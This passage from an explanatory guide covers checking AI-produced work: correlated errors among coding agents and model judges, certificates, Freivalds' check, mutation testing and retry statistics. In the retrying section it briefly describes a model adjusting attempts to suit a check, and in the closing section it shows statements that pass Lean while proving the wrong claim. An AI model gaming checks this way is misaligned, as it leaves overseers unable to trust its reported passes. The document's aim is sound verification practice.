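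In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

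Many of the agents' programs contained the same geometry error. They had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but they used the circle that passes *through* all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The error occurred in all three programming languages and across several companies' models.

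Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. But some groups failed 419 times, because at least two of their three members were wrong on the same inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 competition-style problems in five languages. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional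 solution. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second program would be most useful.

### A second model as judge

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

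Using one model's answers as the answer key for other models distorts the results. Kim and colleagues found that this method overrates models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because it counts a wrong answer as correct whenever the key contains the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever the key is wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Even excellent forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors, because an unlikely event surprises all of them. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how much the models share faulty reasoning.

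Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. People disagreed on many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may reflect a doubtful answer key. But Kohli found much the same lack of independence on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

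The most recent measurements use much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

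Someone might ask a second model to confirm a verdict when each judge is wrong 8% of the time, with ρ = 0.56. By the formula for two checks, both judges are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Two wrong judges always agree when there are only two responses to choose from. The judges agree in 93.5% of all cases, and about 5% of those verdicts are wrong. The second judge's agreement therefore reduces the chance of an error from 8% to about 5%, while an independent judge's agreement would reduce it to under 1%.

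Disagreement is far more useful. The judges differ in the remaining 6.5% of cases, and the first judge is wrong in about half of those. A person who investigates only these cases will find 40% of the first judge's errors with a small part of the work. A second model is therefore a good way to choose which cases to investigate. But the other 60% of the errors are in cases where the judges agree, so agreement is a poor reason to skip a case.

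Choosing a model from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and much weaker ones was only 0.07, but adding weaker judges doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

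A recommended first step is to try the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers, to measure how accurate they are and which errors they share. This requires more cases than one might expect, because if two judges are wrong together on 5% of cases, a set of 100 will contain only about five shared errors.

### Certificates and Freivalds' check

A certificate avoids most of these problems, because a small program can check it without any information about how the system found the answer. For example, the factors 641 and 6,700,417 can certify an AI model's answer that 4,294,967,297 isn't prime. Anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, even if the model's reasoning contained errors.

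Certificates can even show that no better answer exists. Suppose a model has to make *x* + *y* as large as possible while keeping *x* + 2*y* at or below 4 and 2*x* + *y* at or below 5. It answers that the maximum is 3, with *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. These values satisfy both limits, but others might give a larger total. The certificate is the instruction to add the two limits, which gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 9, so *x* + *y* can never exceed 3.

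A certificate catches any error that makes the answer wrong for the problem as stated. It misses errors in the problem itself, such as an incorrectly copied limit, and it depends on the small program being right. A formal proof is a certificate of this kind, and running several proof checkers on it reduces the risk from a fault in any one of them. Checking usually takes very little effort, but many claims, such as sales forecasts, have no certificate that a small program could check.

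Sometimes a random test can take the place of a certificate. Suppose a model claims that the matrix *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. (A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers.) The ordinary way to calculate the product takes *n*³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a faster way to check it:

1. Choose a random vector *r*, which is a column of *n* numbers, by tossing a coin for each number to make it 0 or 1.
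2. Calculate *Br*, then multiply the result by *A* to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Calculate *Cr*, and reject *C* if it differs from *A*(*Br*).

A correct *C* always passes, because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*. For example, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model's *C* has 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check rejects *C*. The vector (1, 1) also exposes the error. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't, because they multiply the column with the error by zero, so the wrong answer passes half the time.

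A wrong answer has at most a 1/2 chance of passing the check, whatever the size of the matrices. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The check passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Suppose all the coins have been tossed except the one for position *j* of *r*. Changing that last number from 0 to 1 changes entry *i* of *Dr* by *d*, so at most one of the two equally likely outcomes can make that entry zero.

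Each repeat of the check with new coin tosses halves this limit. After 20 rounds, a wrong *C* has at most one chance in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of passing them all. Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 1000, that is 3 million per round and 60 million for all 20, compared with a billion for recalculating the product. The real saving is greater, since multiplying by 0 or 1 takes almost no work.

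The 20 rounds count as 20 independent checks because each uses fresh coin tosses. By the formula in the previous section, 20 answers from a language model with ρ = 0.3 between their errors would count as only three. Each round has at most a one-half chance of missing any wrong *C*, so nobody has to plant errors to estimate the miss rate.

In Freivalds' check, the tester must choose *r* after receiving *C*, because a system given *r* in advance could produce a wrong matrix that passes. Computers round most decimal numbers, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and errors of that size can pass. The check also cannot reveal that *A* or *B* contains the wrong data.

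### A second implementation

In *differential testing*, a tester gives the same inputs to two programs that should do the same job and compares their outputs. Nobody has to know the right answers, so the firm could compare two invoice programs on thousands of generated lists. A difference means at least one program is wrong or the specification allows both results. For example, two invoices with the same date can come out in either order, so the comparison should ignore their order to avoid false alarms.

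*Never verify a result with the tool that produced it* (2026) describes a program that garbled the tags in the headers of text files. An unrelated program read one of these files correctly, which showed that the fault was in the first program, not the file. The article claims that if the two programs had agreed, the first would have been cleared, but that seems too optimistic after Knight and Leveson's experiment. The article also suggests comparing values at each stage of a longer process. If a date is right in the original record and in the saved file but wrong on the published page, the fault must come after saving.

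Some systems make this comparison while running. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings and disconnected the control system if their outputs differed too much. The aircraft could continue and land safely without that system, so there was no need to determine which program was wrong.

Differential testing is good at finding slips and faults that nobody thought to look for, but it misses mistakes that both programs share. Using a different algorithm helps more than using a different author or programming language. To test the programs in the missile experiment, one could write a slow program that tries thousands of possible centres for the circle and checks whether all three points are close enough to any one of them. This would expose the geometry mistake, except in borderline cases, because it never uses the circle through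 the points. For edge cases, where Nogueira and colleagues found the most overlap, a few answers worked out by hand may be more useful than another program. Most of the work in differential testing is writing the second program and investigating the differences.

### Working out the answer again

A person or model can also work out the answer from the original materials before seeing the system's answer. The firm's bookkeeper could add up the paper invoices for March and write down the total before looking at the program's figure. If she saw the program's figure first, she might stop looking for missing invoices as soon as her total matched it.

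*The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* illustrates this with an invented company that is replacing an old payment service. An AI assistant lists every place where the company's software uses the service, updates them all and passes its tests. The company then gives a second assistant the software and the written plan, but not the first assistant's notes. The second assistant's own list includes several places that the first search missed because another program generates that code. Because the case is invented, it isn't evidence of how often the method works.

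The method is particularly useful for catching omissions, because comparing two separate lists reveals an item missing from one of them. But both derivations can start from the same bad source. Anyone who had reworked Erdős's problem 75 from the website would have solved the same misstated problem as Aletheia. Working everything out again also roughly doubles the work, so it is often best reserved for the figures or steps that matter most.

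### New data and outside experts

Checking a claim about the world may require new observations. Suppose a model analyses a firm's survey of 50 customers and reports that 64% prefer a new milk label. Repeating the analysis on the same answers can reveal a calculation error, but it can't show whether those customers were unusual. To find that out, the firm has to ask other customers.

A firm that surveys new customers to check a claim that people prefer its new label should first work out how many to ask. Suppose it asks 50 and accepts the claim if at least 29 prefer the new label. It will accept the claim about 16% of the time even if customers have no preference, and reject it about 15% of the time if 64% actually prefer the new label. With 200 customers and a threshold of 114, these rates fall to about 3% and 2%. If the firm suspects that the original sample was biased, it also has to choose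 customers differently. Asking 200 more people outside the same shop, with the same leading question, could easily repeat the original error. New experiments tend to be slow and expensive, but they can expose mistakes in the data that rereading the analysis would not.

An outside expert is most useful when the failure comes from a missing piece of knowledge. The firm could ask its accountant, "If a customer returns goods in April that we invoiced in March, which month's total should change?" The accountant can answer this in a minute without reading any code, and the firm can turn the answer into a test. This would be better than sending the accountant the whole program and asking whether it looks right, which would be an ordinary review with the usual miss rates.

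The question should leave out the system's answer, which could influence the expert. Someone other than the system should write it, because a system that fails to account for returned goods will also leave them out of the question. The expert also answers only the question asked, so the accountant won't notice that the program drops duplicates. Experts can be wrong or disagree, as the mathematicians did over problem 1051, and a second expert trained in the same tradition may share the first one's errors.

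### Matching the method to the failure

The best method depends on which failure is at the top of the list:

| Likeliest failure | Method to try first | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong solution to a clearly stated problem | A certificate and a small program to check it | A wrongly stated problem |
| An error in a large matrix calculation | Freivalds' check | Wrong input data |
| A programming slip, or a fault on unusual inputs | A second implementation with a different algorithm | A misreading that both programs share |
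| An omission or an unsupported step | Working out the answer again without seeing the first one | An error in the source material |
| A false claim about the world | An experiment with new data | A flaw in the design that the new experiment repeats |
| A misread request or an unknown convention | One precise question to the person who made the request, or to an expert | Anything the question doesn't cover |

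For the invoice program, the firm could ask its bookkeeper whether the day or the month comes first in dates, then compare the program's output with a second program's on generated lists. The bookkeeper's answer would expose a misreading that both programs might share, and the comparison would catch slips she would never see. If the firm can do only one of these for now, it should start with the question, because asking takes a minute and whoever writes the second program will need the answer too.

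## Testing the check and deciding how much checking is enough

The ranking of the invoice firm's risks was based on the assumption that comparing the totals before and after sorting catches 90% of the programs that lose invoices. To measure a rate like this, a tester needs cases where she already knows the right verdict. She plants faults of the kind the check targets and counts how many the check catches. She also runs the check on correct work and counts the false alarms.

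### Planting faults

Suppose the tester takes a correct sorting program and makes 40 faulty copies that each lose invoices in a different way. One drops duplicates, another skips the last invoice, and a third leaves out any invoice without a date. The comparison of totals rejects 36 of the 40, so its estimated catch rate is 90% and its miss rate 10%. (These numbers are invented.) Two of the four it misses overwrite one invoice with another for the same amount, and the other two drop an invoice together with the refund that cancels it.

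The faults need to differ from one another. If all 40 copies dropped duplicates, they would amount to one test repeated 40 times, and the comparison would probably have caught every one.

Even with varied faults, 40 is a small sample. A 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 77% to 96%. It contains every catch rate *c* for which a result of 36 would be within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number:

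|36 − 40*c*| ≤ 1.96 √(40*c*(1 − *c*))

If the true rate were 77%, the tester would expect the check to find about 31 faults, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 36 would be just inside the limit. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 23%. With four times as many planted faults and the same share found, the interval would be half as wide.

Next, the tester runs the comparison on 40 programs that she knows to be correct, and it rejects two. That is a false alarm rate of 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 17%. The cause is rounding. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6, so sorting the invoices can change their total slightly. She can fix this by ignoring differences of less than a cent. She should then run the faulty programs again, because a more tolerant check may miss more of them.

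It's easy to skip testing a check on correct programs and so miss that it rejects everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checks that AI models wrote to verify AI agents' work. Some rejected every test case, right or wrong, and these accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false alarms. About a third of the checks in one batch of 222 did this. Running each check on a few correct outputs would have exposed them.

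Reducing false alarms can raise the miss rate. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66% to 90% of tasks across four settings. The tests it designed for itself passed only 6% of tasks in the strictest setting and 64% in the most lenient, but they rarely accepted a failed attempt. After calibration, the tests passed 67% to 87% of tasks, but they accepted 13% to 53% of the failed attempts and still rejected about a quarter of the successful ones.

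### Mutation testing

Writing 40 faulty programs by hand takes time. *Mutation testing* automates the work by making small changes to a program and counting how many of them its tests detect:

1. Run the tests on the original program and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make one small change, such as replacing `<` with `>`. The changed program is called a *mutant*.
3. Rerun the tests. If any of them fails, the tests have detected the mutant.
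4. Undo the change and repeat with a different one.
5. Divide the number of detected mutants by the total to get the *mutation score*, then look at the mutants that no test detected.

*Lecture 2*, from a university course, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. In Python it would be:

```python
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

The only test expects `smaller(1, 2)` to return 1. If a mutation changes `<` to `>`, the function returns 2, so the test fails and detects the mutant. If a mutation deletes the `if` statement, the function always returns `b`. The test detects that too, but a test of `smaller(2, 1)` would not, because `b` is then the right answer.

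If `<` becomes `<=`, no test can detect the change. The two versions differ only when the numbers are equal, and then the function returns the same value either way. Mutants like this are called *equivalent*, and they make the score too low. If tests detect 80 of 100 mutants and 12 of the others are equivalent, the score is 80%, but the tests have detected 91% of the mutants that can be detected. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so a person may have to examine the ones the tests don't detect.

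Programmers more often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage is easier to calculate but is weak evidence that the tests would detect a mistake. A test that called `smaller(1, 2)` and `smaller(2, 1)` and ignored the results would run every line and detect none of these mutants.

The counting software can also be faulty. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) compared two ways of having AI models write tests for mutants that earlier tests had missed. One made a single attempt, and the other used repeated rounds of criticism. The researchers had set their criterion for success before any run, but their software was silently discarding some of the rounds. For one program, each method seemed to find four mutants that the other missed. When they fixed the software and reran the comparison, the repeated rounds found every mutant that the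 single attempt found, plus 32 more.

### Planted faults and real ones

A mutation score is useful only if tests that detect small artificial changes, called mutants, also detect the mistakes that people and models make. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But only one program in that experiment had real faults, and other researchers who repeated the work found only a weak relationship for that program. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) describes this history and reports a much larger experiment.

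Researchers collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the program's tests with and without a test that exposed it. If the tests detected more mutants with that test included, they counted the fault as coupled to mutants, meaning that someone who wrote tests to catch those mutants might have caught the fault too.

This was true of 73% of the faults. For about 10%, the usual kinds of mutation were too limited, but a new kind, such as swapping two arguments of a function, might have helped. The other 17% did not correspond to any simple change, most often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm.

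The 73% may be somewhat inflated, because a test that runs new lines of code will probably detect some mutants in those lines anyway. When the additional test ran no new lines, it detected more mutants only 59% of the time. Still, tests with higher mutation scores were generally better at finding real faults, and in four of the five programs the score was a significantly better predictor of this than coverage.

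A mutation score of 90% doesn't mean that the tests would catch 90% of real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutations may include too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few faults in algorithms. Misreadings are probably even less well represented, because a model that misunderstands a request can write a sound program for a different task, which has little in common with a program with one wrong symbol. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no earlier work had systematically studied whether mutants resemble real faults in machine-learning software.

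The best faults to plant are often ones that have already happened. Just and colleagues restored each real fault by reversing the developer's fix, and the firm could do the same with faults from its incident log or an audit. Faults that nobody has noticed yet may be harder to catch.

### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

A large program has far more possible mutants than anyone could examine. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2021) reports that when Google began showing mutants to its developers, they considered 85% unproductive. Google now mutates only the lines a programmer has just changed and filters out the kinds of mutant developers have found useless. This raised the productive share from 15% to 89%.

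*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google. The more often developers had seen undetected mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it. The study also examined serious faults that Google had already fixed, and found that mutation testing would have pointed to a gap in the tests when programmers introduced those faults. It wasn't a randomised experiment, although the researchers considered and rejected three other explanations for the increase in testing.

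Meta has used language models to plant faults of a chosen kind. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes a fault similar to an earlier privacy fault into other code. If the existing tests miss the planted fault, the model writes a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the original.

In late 2024 the system went through 10,795 classes (units of code) and produced 571 new tests. A team that cared only about coverage would have discarded 277 of them because they ran no new lines. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Asking a model for a particular kind of fault evidently doesn't guarantee a test for that kind, so someone has to check the faults it planted before using the results as a miss rate.

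### What a clean run shows

Planted faults measure how good the check is. To find out how often the program fails, the firm can run it on cases drawn at random from real use. By the *rule of three*, if none of *n* cases fails, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. A program that fails on a share *r* of cases has a (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives

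*r* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the failure rate were any higher than this, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

After 300 clean cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the firm sorts one list every working day, a 1% failure rate would mean two or three faulty lists a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. A targeted check usually takes far less work if someone can describe the rare failure in advance.

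The limit applies only to the kind of cases the tester ran. Suppose 5% of the firm's real lists contain a repeated invoice, and the program fails on all of those. If the tester uses a generator that never repeats an invoice, she will see no failures in 300 cases and calculate a limit of 1%, although the true failure rate is 5%. If she had drawn 300 lists at random from the firm's records, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about one in five million. Real records can also be misleading if the business has changed since they were made, or if all the lists come from the same quiet week.

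If the check misses a share *m* of the failed cases, the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)). With 300 clean cases, a 10% miss rate raises it from 1% to 1.1%. But the check misses some faults every time. For example, comparing totals never reveals that the program has overwritten an invoice with another for the same amount, so 300 clean cases set no limit on how often that happens.

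If a case fails and a programmer repairs the program, the firm needs new cases. The programmer will have kept working until the old ones passed, so passing them is now only weak evidence that the program works.

### Retrying until something passes

The same problem occurs when a model keeps producing new outputs until one passes. Suppose a task is beyond the model, so every attempt is wrong, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is

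1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Like repeated votes, real attempts are seldom independent. If the model made exactly the same mistake each time, the chance would stay at 5%. If its attempts were similar but not identical, the chance would usually be between 5% and 64%. It can exceed 64% if the model sees why each attempt failed and adjusts its work to suit the check.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how much retrying can achieve on a single task. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt passes, and *g* the chance that it passes and is also correct. If a user makes *N* independent attempts and picks one at random from those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct output is

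(*g*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

More attempts bring the part in brackets closer to 1, because it's more likely that at least one will pass. They don't change *g*/*s*, the share of passing attempts that are correct. That share is zero on a task the model can't solve.

Retrying therefore does the most damage when a model faces a mixture of easy and impossible tasks. Suppose it gets 80% of its attempts right on half of the tasks and never solves the other half. The check misses 5% of wrong attempts and has no false alarms, and the user accepts the first attempt that passes. The results depend heavily on which attempt that is:

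| Attempt accepted | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 7% |
| Second | 25% |
| Third | 61% |

By the third attempt, the model has solved most of the tasks it can solve, so about 96% of the remaining tasks are impossible. If the user allows 20 attempts per task, about 40% of accepted outputs are wrong. Someone who knew only that they had passed a check with a 5% miss rate would expect far fewer errors.

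Iyengar's data show how much tasks can vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, had an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would have included a correct one 96% of the time. They did so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on programming tasks by taking programs that passed a standard set of tests and running a larger hidden set on them. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the standard tests and fail the hidden ones. With a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for a weak model it could be zero. The models are now old, but the same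 trade-off applies to newer ones whenever the tests are imperfect and some tasks are too hard for the model.

One remedy is a held-back check, which neither the model nor the user sees until they have settled on a final output. If it also misses 5% of wrong outputs, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, the 64% falls to about 3%. A held-back check works only once, because if the output fails and the user asks for another attempt, the check becomes part of the retrying. The next output then needs a new one.

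Limiting the number of attempts also helps. Allowing three attempts instead of 20 cuts the chance of accepting a wrong output on an impossible task from 64% to 14%. In the example with mixed tasks, a second attempt is about three times as likely to add a correct output as a wrong one, but a third is more likely to add a wrong one. The firm should therefore stop after two attempts if a wrong program costs it as much as a correct one is worth.

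If a connection drops before a check gives a verdict, running the check again on the same output doesn't give a wrong program an extra chance to pass. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) let coding agents automatically repeat certain queries that failed for technical reasons, up to three attempts in total.

Whatever the limit, the firm should count every attempt, including those it throws away. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests. Depending on the model, the agents completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60% to 84% at least once in eight attempts. A report that gave only the second range would mislead someone who planned to run the agent once. The firm also needs the count to work out how accurate the check must be. For the chance of a false pass to stay at 5% over 20 independent attempts, the check can miss only about 0.26%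 of wrong outputs.

### When to stop adding checks

Another check is worth adding as long as the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the resources needed to write it, run it and investigate its false alarms. The harm prevented per output is the remaining risk from the earlier ranking, *p* × *m* × *h*, multiplied by the share of the remaining failures that the new check catches. The tester should estimate that share using planted faults that the existing checks missed, since catching the others again prevents no further harm.

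Suppose the invoice firm accepts 100 programs a year and already compares totals. As before, each undetected failure costs it $500. An hour of work costs $60, each false alarm takes half an hour to dismiss, and running the checks costs almost nothing. The firm considers three more checks in the order shown, with invented figures for one year:

| New check | Harm averted | Cost of writing it | Cost of false alarms | Add it? |
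|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the dates in order? | $1,600 | $120 | $30 | Yes |
| Does each invoice occur the right number of times? | $400 | $60 | $60 | Yes |
| Does a second program give the same result? | $250 | $600 | $150 | No |

The date check averts $16 of expected harm per program, as in the earlier ranking. After the firm adds the first two checks, only $5 of expected harm per program remains, and the second program would avert half of that.

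It makes sense to add the check with the largest net benefit first, then recalculate the net benefit of the others. If the firm had considered the second program first, when the remaining risk was still $25 per program, it would have expected to avert $1,250 of harm for $750. The date check averts more harm for a fifth of the price.

The decision also depends on volume. The second program would pay for itself if the firm accepted more than 600 programs a year, because the cost of writing it would be spread over more programs. But if each false alarm took an hour instead of half an hour, the check would lose money at any volume, because the alarms would cost $3 per program and the check would avert only $2.50 of harm.

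False alarms can take little time to dismiss. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, generated tests intended to fail if a proposed change to Meta's software had introduced a bug. After filtering the failures, they sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the change in behaviour was intentional. Eight of the alerts identified real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. At five minutes each, the other 33 alerts would have taken less than three hours in total, not counting the computing and human review that came before the messages.

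Other checks produce results that take longer to investigate. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) points out that the time people spend reviewing mutants often outweighs the savings from a cheap method of generating them. It recommends measuring the cost per useful fault rather than the cost per mutant.

The same reasoning helps decide how precisely to measure a check's miss rate. The date check would be worth its $150 even if it caught only one date failure in ten, so the firm doesn't need to test it on hundreds of planted faults before adding it. A larger trial makes sense when the result could change the decision, or when someone else will rely on the miss rate.

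Expected cost is a poor guide when a single failure could ruin the firm, or when nobody can estimate the harm. The firm might then set a maximum failure rate and use the rule of three to work out how many cases without a failure it needs. If that number is impractical, it can restrict what the program is allowed to do, for example by having a person approve each payment.

### Reporting a pass

The word "passed" on its own doesn't give a reader enough information to repeat any of these calculations. A report should state which failure the check targeted, its miss rate, the cases run, who ran it and what nobody checked. For the invoice program, it might contain the following:

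| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Failure targeted | The program loses invoices. |
| Miss rate | The check missed 4 of 40 varied planted faults (10%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 23%). |
| Cases run | The program had no failures on 300 lists drawn at random from last year's records. This was the second version; the first failed on a separate set of lists. |
| Who ran it | The firm's bookkeeper ran the check, using totals from the paper invoices. She didn't write the program. |
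| What nobody checked | Nobody tested date order, or whether the program can drop an invoice together with its refund. |

Mentioning the failed first version lets readers take the retrying into account. Naming the bookkeeper and the source of her totals lets them judge how independent the check was. The last row is easy to leave out, but without it readers may assume that the pass also covers date order.

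The report should identify any check that couldn't run. *Knowing When to Stop* requires agents that can't run or read the tests for their work to mark it as unverified and name the obstacle. *CheckerBench* (2026), which has AI agents write programs that look for bugs in code, doesn't allow a pass when evidence is missing.

Counts are more informative than percentages alone because they let readers work out the uncertainty. An agent passes *CheckerBench* if at most 25% of its sampled warnings are false, but the sample contains at most ten warnings. An agent with two false warnings out of ten passes with a false-warning rate of 20%, although its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

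## Formal proofs of the wrong statement

The strongest check for an AI-written proof is usually a proof assistant such as Lean. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before. Kernels occasionally have bugs, but otherwise an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, so almost no invalid proofs get through.

Lean can accept a proof of a formal statement that isn't the one people wanted proved. A formal statement is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the informal one. Lean's kernel can't test faithfulness because it processes only the formal text. Once Lean has accepted a proof, an unfaithful statement is usually the most likely remaining failure, much as misreading the problem was for the Erdős answers with valid proofs.

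The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have a verified proof, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it. The guide's last requirement is that a Lean expert can confirm the statement matches the claim.

### The extreme value theorem in three versions

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a maximum there. For real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. A faithful version in Lean is:

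```lean
theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first line introduces a set *K* and a function *f*. The second gives the hypotheses that *K* is compact and nonempty and that *f* is continuous on *K*. The last line is the conclusion that *K* contains a point *x* where *f* is at least as large as at every other point *y* of *K*. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every".

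Suppose the author leaves out `hne`. The statement then also covers the empty set, which is compact, and on which every function is continuous because there is no point where continuity could fail. The conclusion requires a point in *K*, and the empty set has none, so the statement is false. Mathematicians easily overlook this because they rarely think about functions on the empty set. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts tried to prove a sample of AI-written statements that AI provers had failed to prove. They couldn't prove 22% of them, mostly because of missing hypotheses such as non-emptiness.

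Now suppose the author keeps all the hypotheses but swaps the two halves of the conclusion:

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This means that for every *y* there is an *x*, which may depend on *y*, such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*). Choosing *x* = *y* always works, so the statement is true for any function on any set. It holds even for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where *f* has no maximum. Lean accepts a one-line proof that uses none of the hypotheses.

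The version without `hne` is false, so nobody can prove it, and its author will eventually notice that something is wrong. The swapped version uses the same symbols as the faithful one and passes at once. Checking that a proof is accepted therefore rules out false statements, but not true statements that differ from the intended one.

### How a statement can be unfaithful

The *hypotheses* may be too few or too many. Leaving one out often makes a statement false, but not always. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give the example of an exercise about linear maps on a finite-dimensional vector space, whose formal version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's library does, although they write that it needs the omitted condition. The formal version is therefore still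 true, and a proof of it would also prove the exercise. An added hypothesis is more worrying, because it makes the theorem easier to prove and less useful. If the extreme value theorem required *f* to be differentiable, it would no longer apply to the absolute value function.

The *order of the quantifiers* ("for every" and "there exists") may change, as in the swapped conclusion.

The formal statement may have the wrong *domain or definition*. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes an exercise about real and complex vector spaces whose formal version covers only complex ones. Definitions are harder to check by eye because Lean functions must return a value for every input. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, dividing by zero gives 0, and a matrix with no inverse has the zero matrix as its "inverse".

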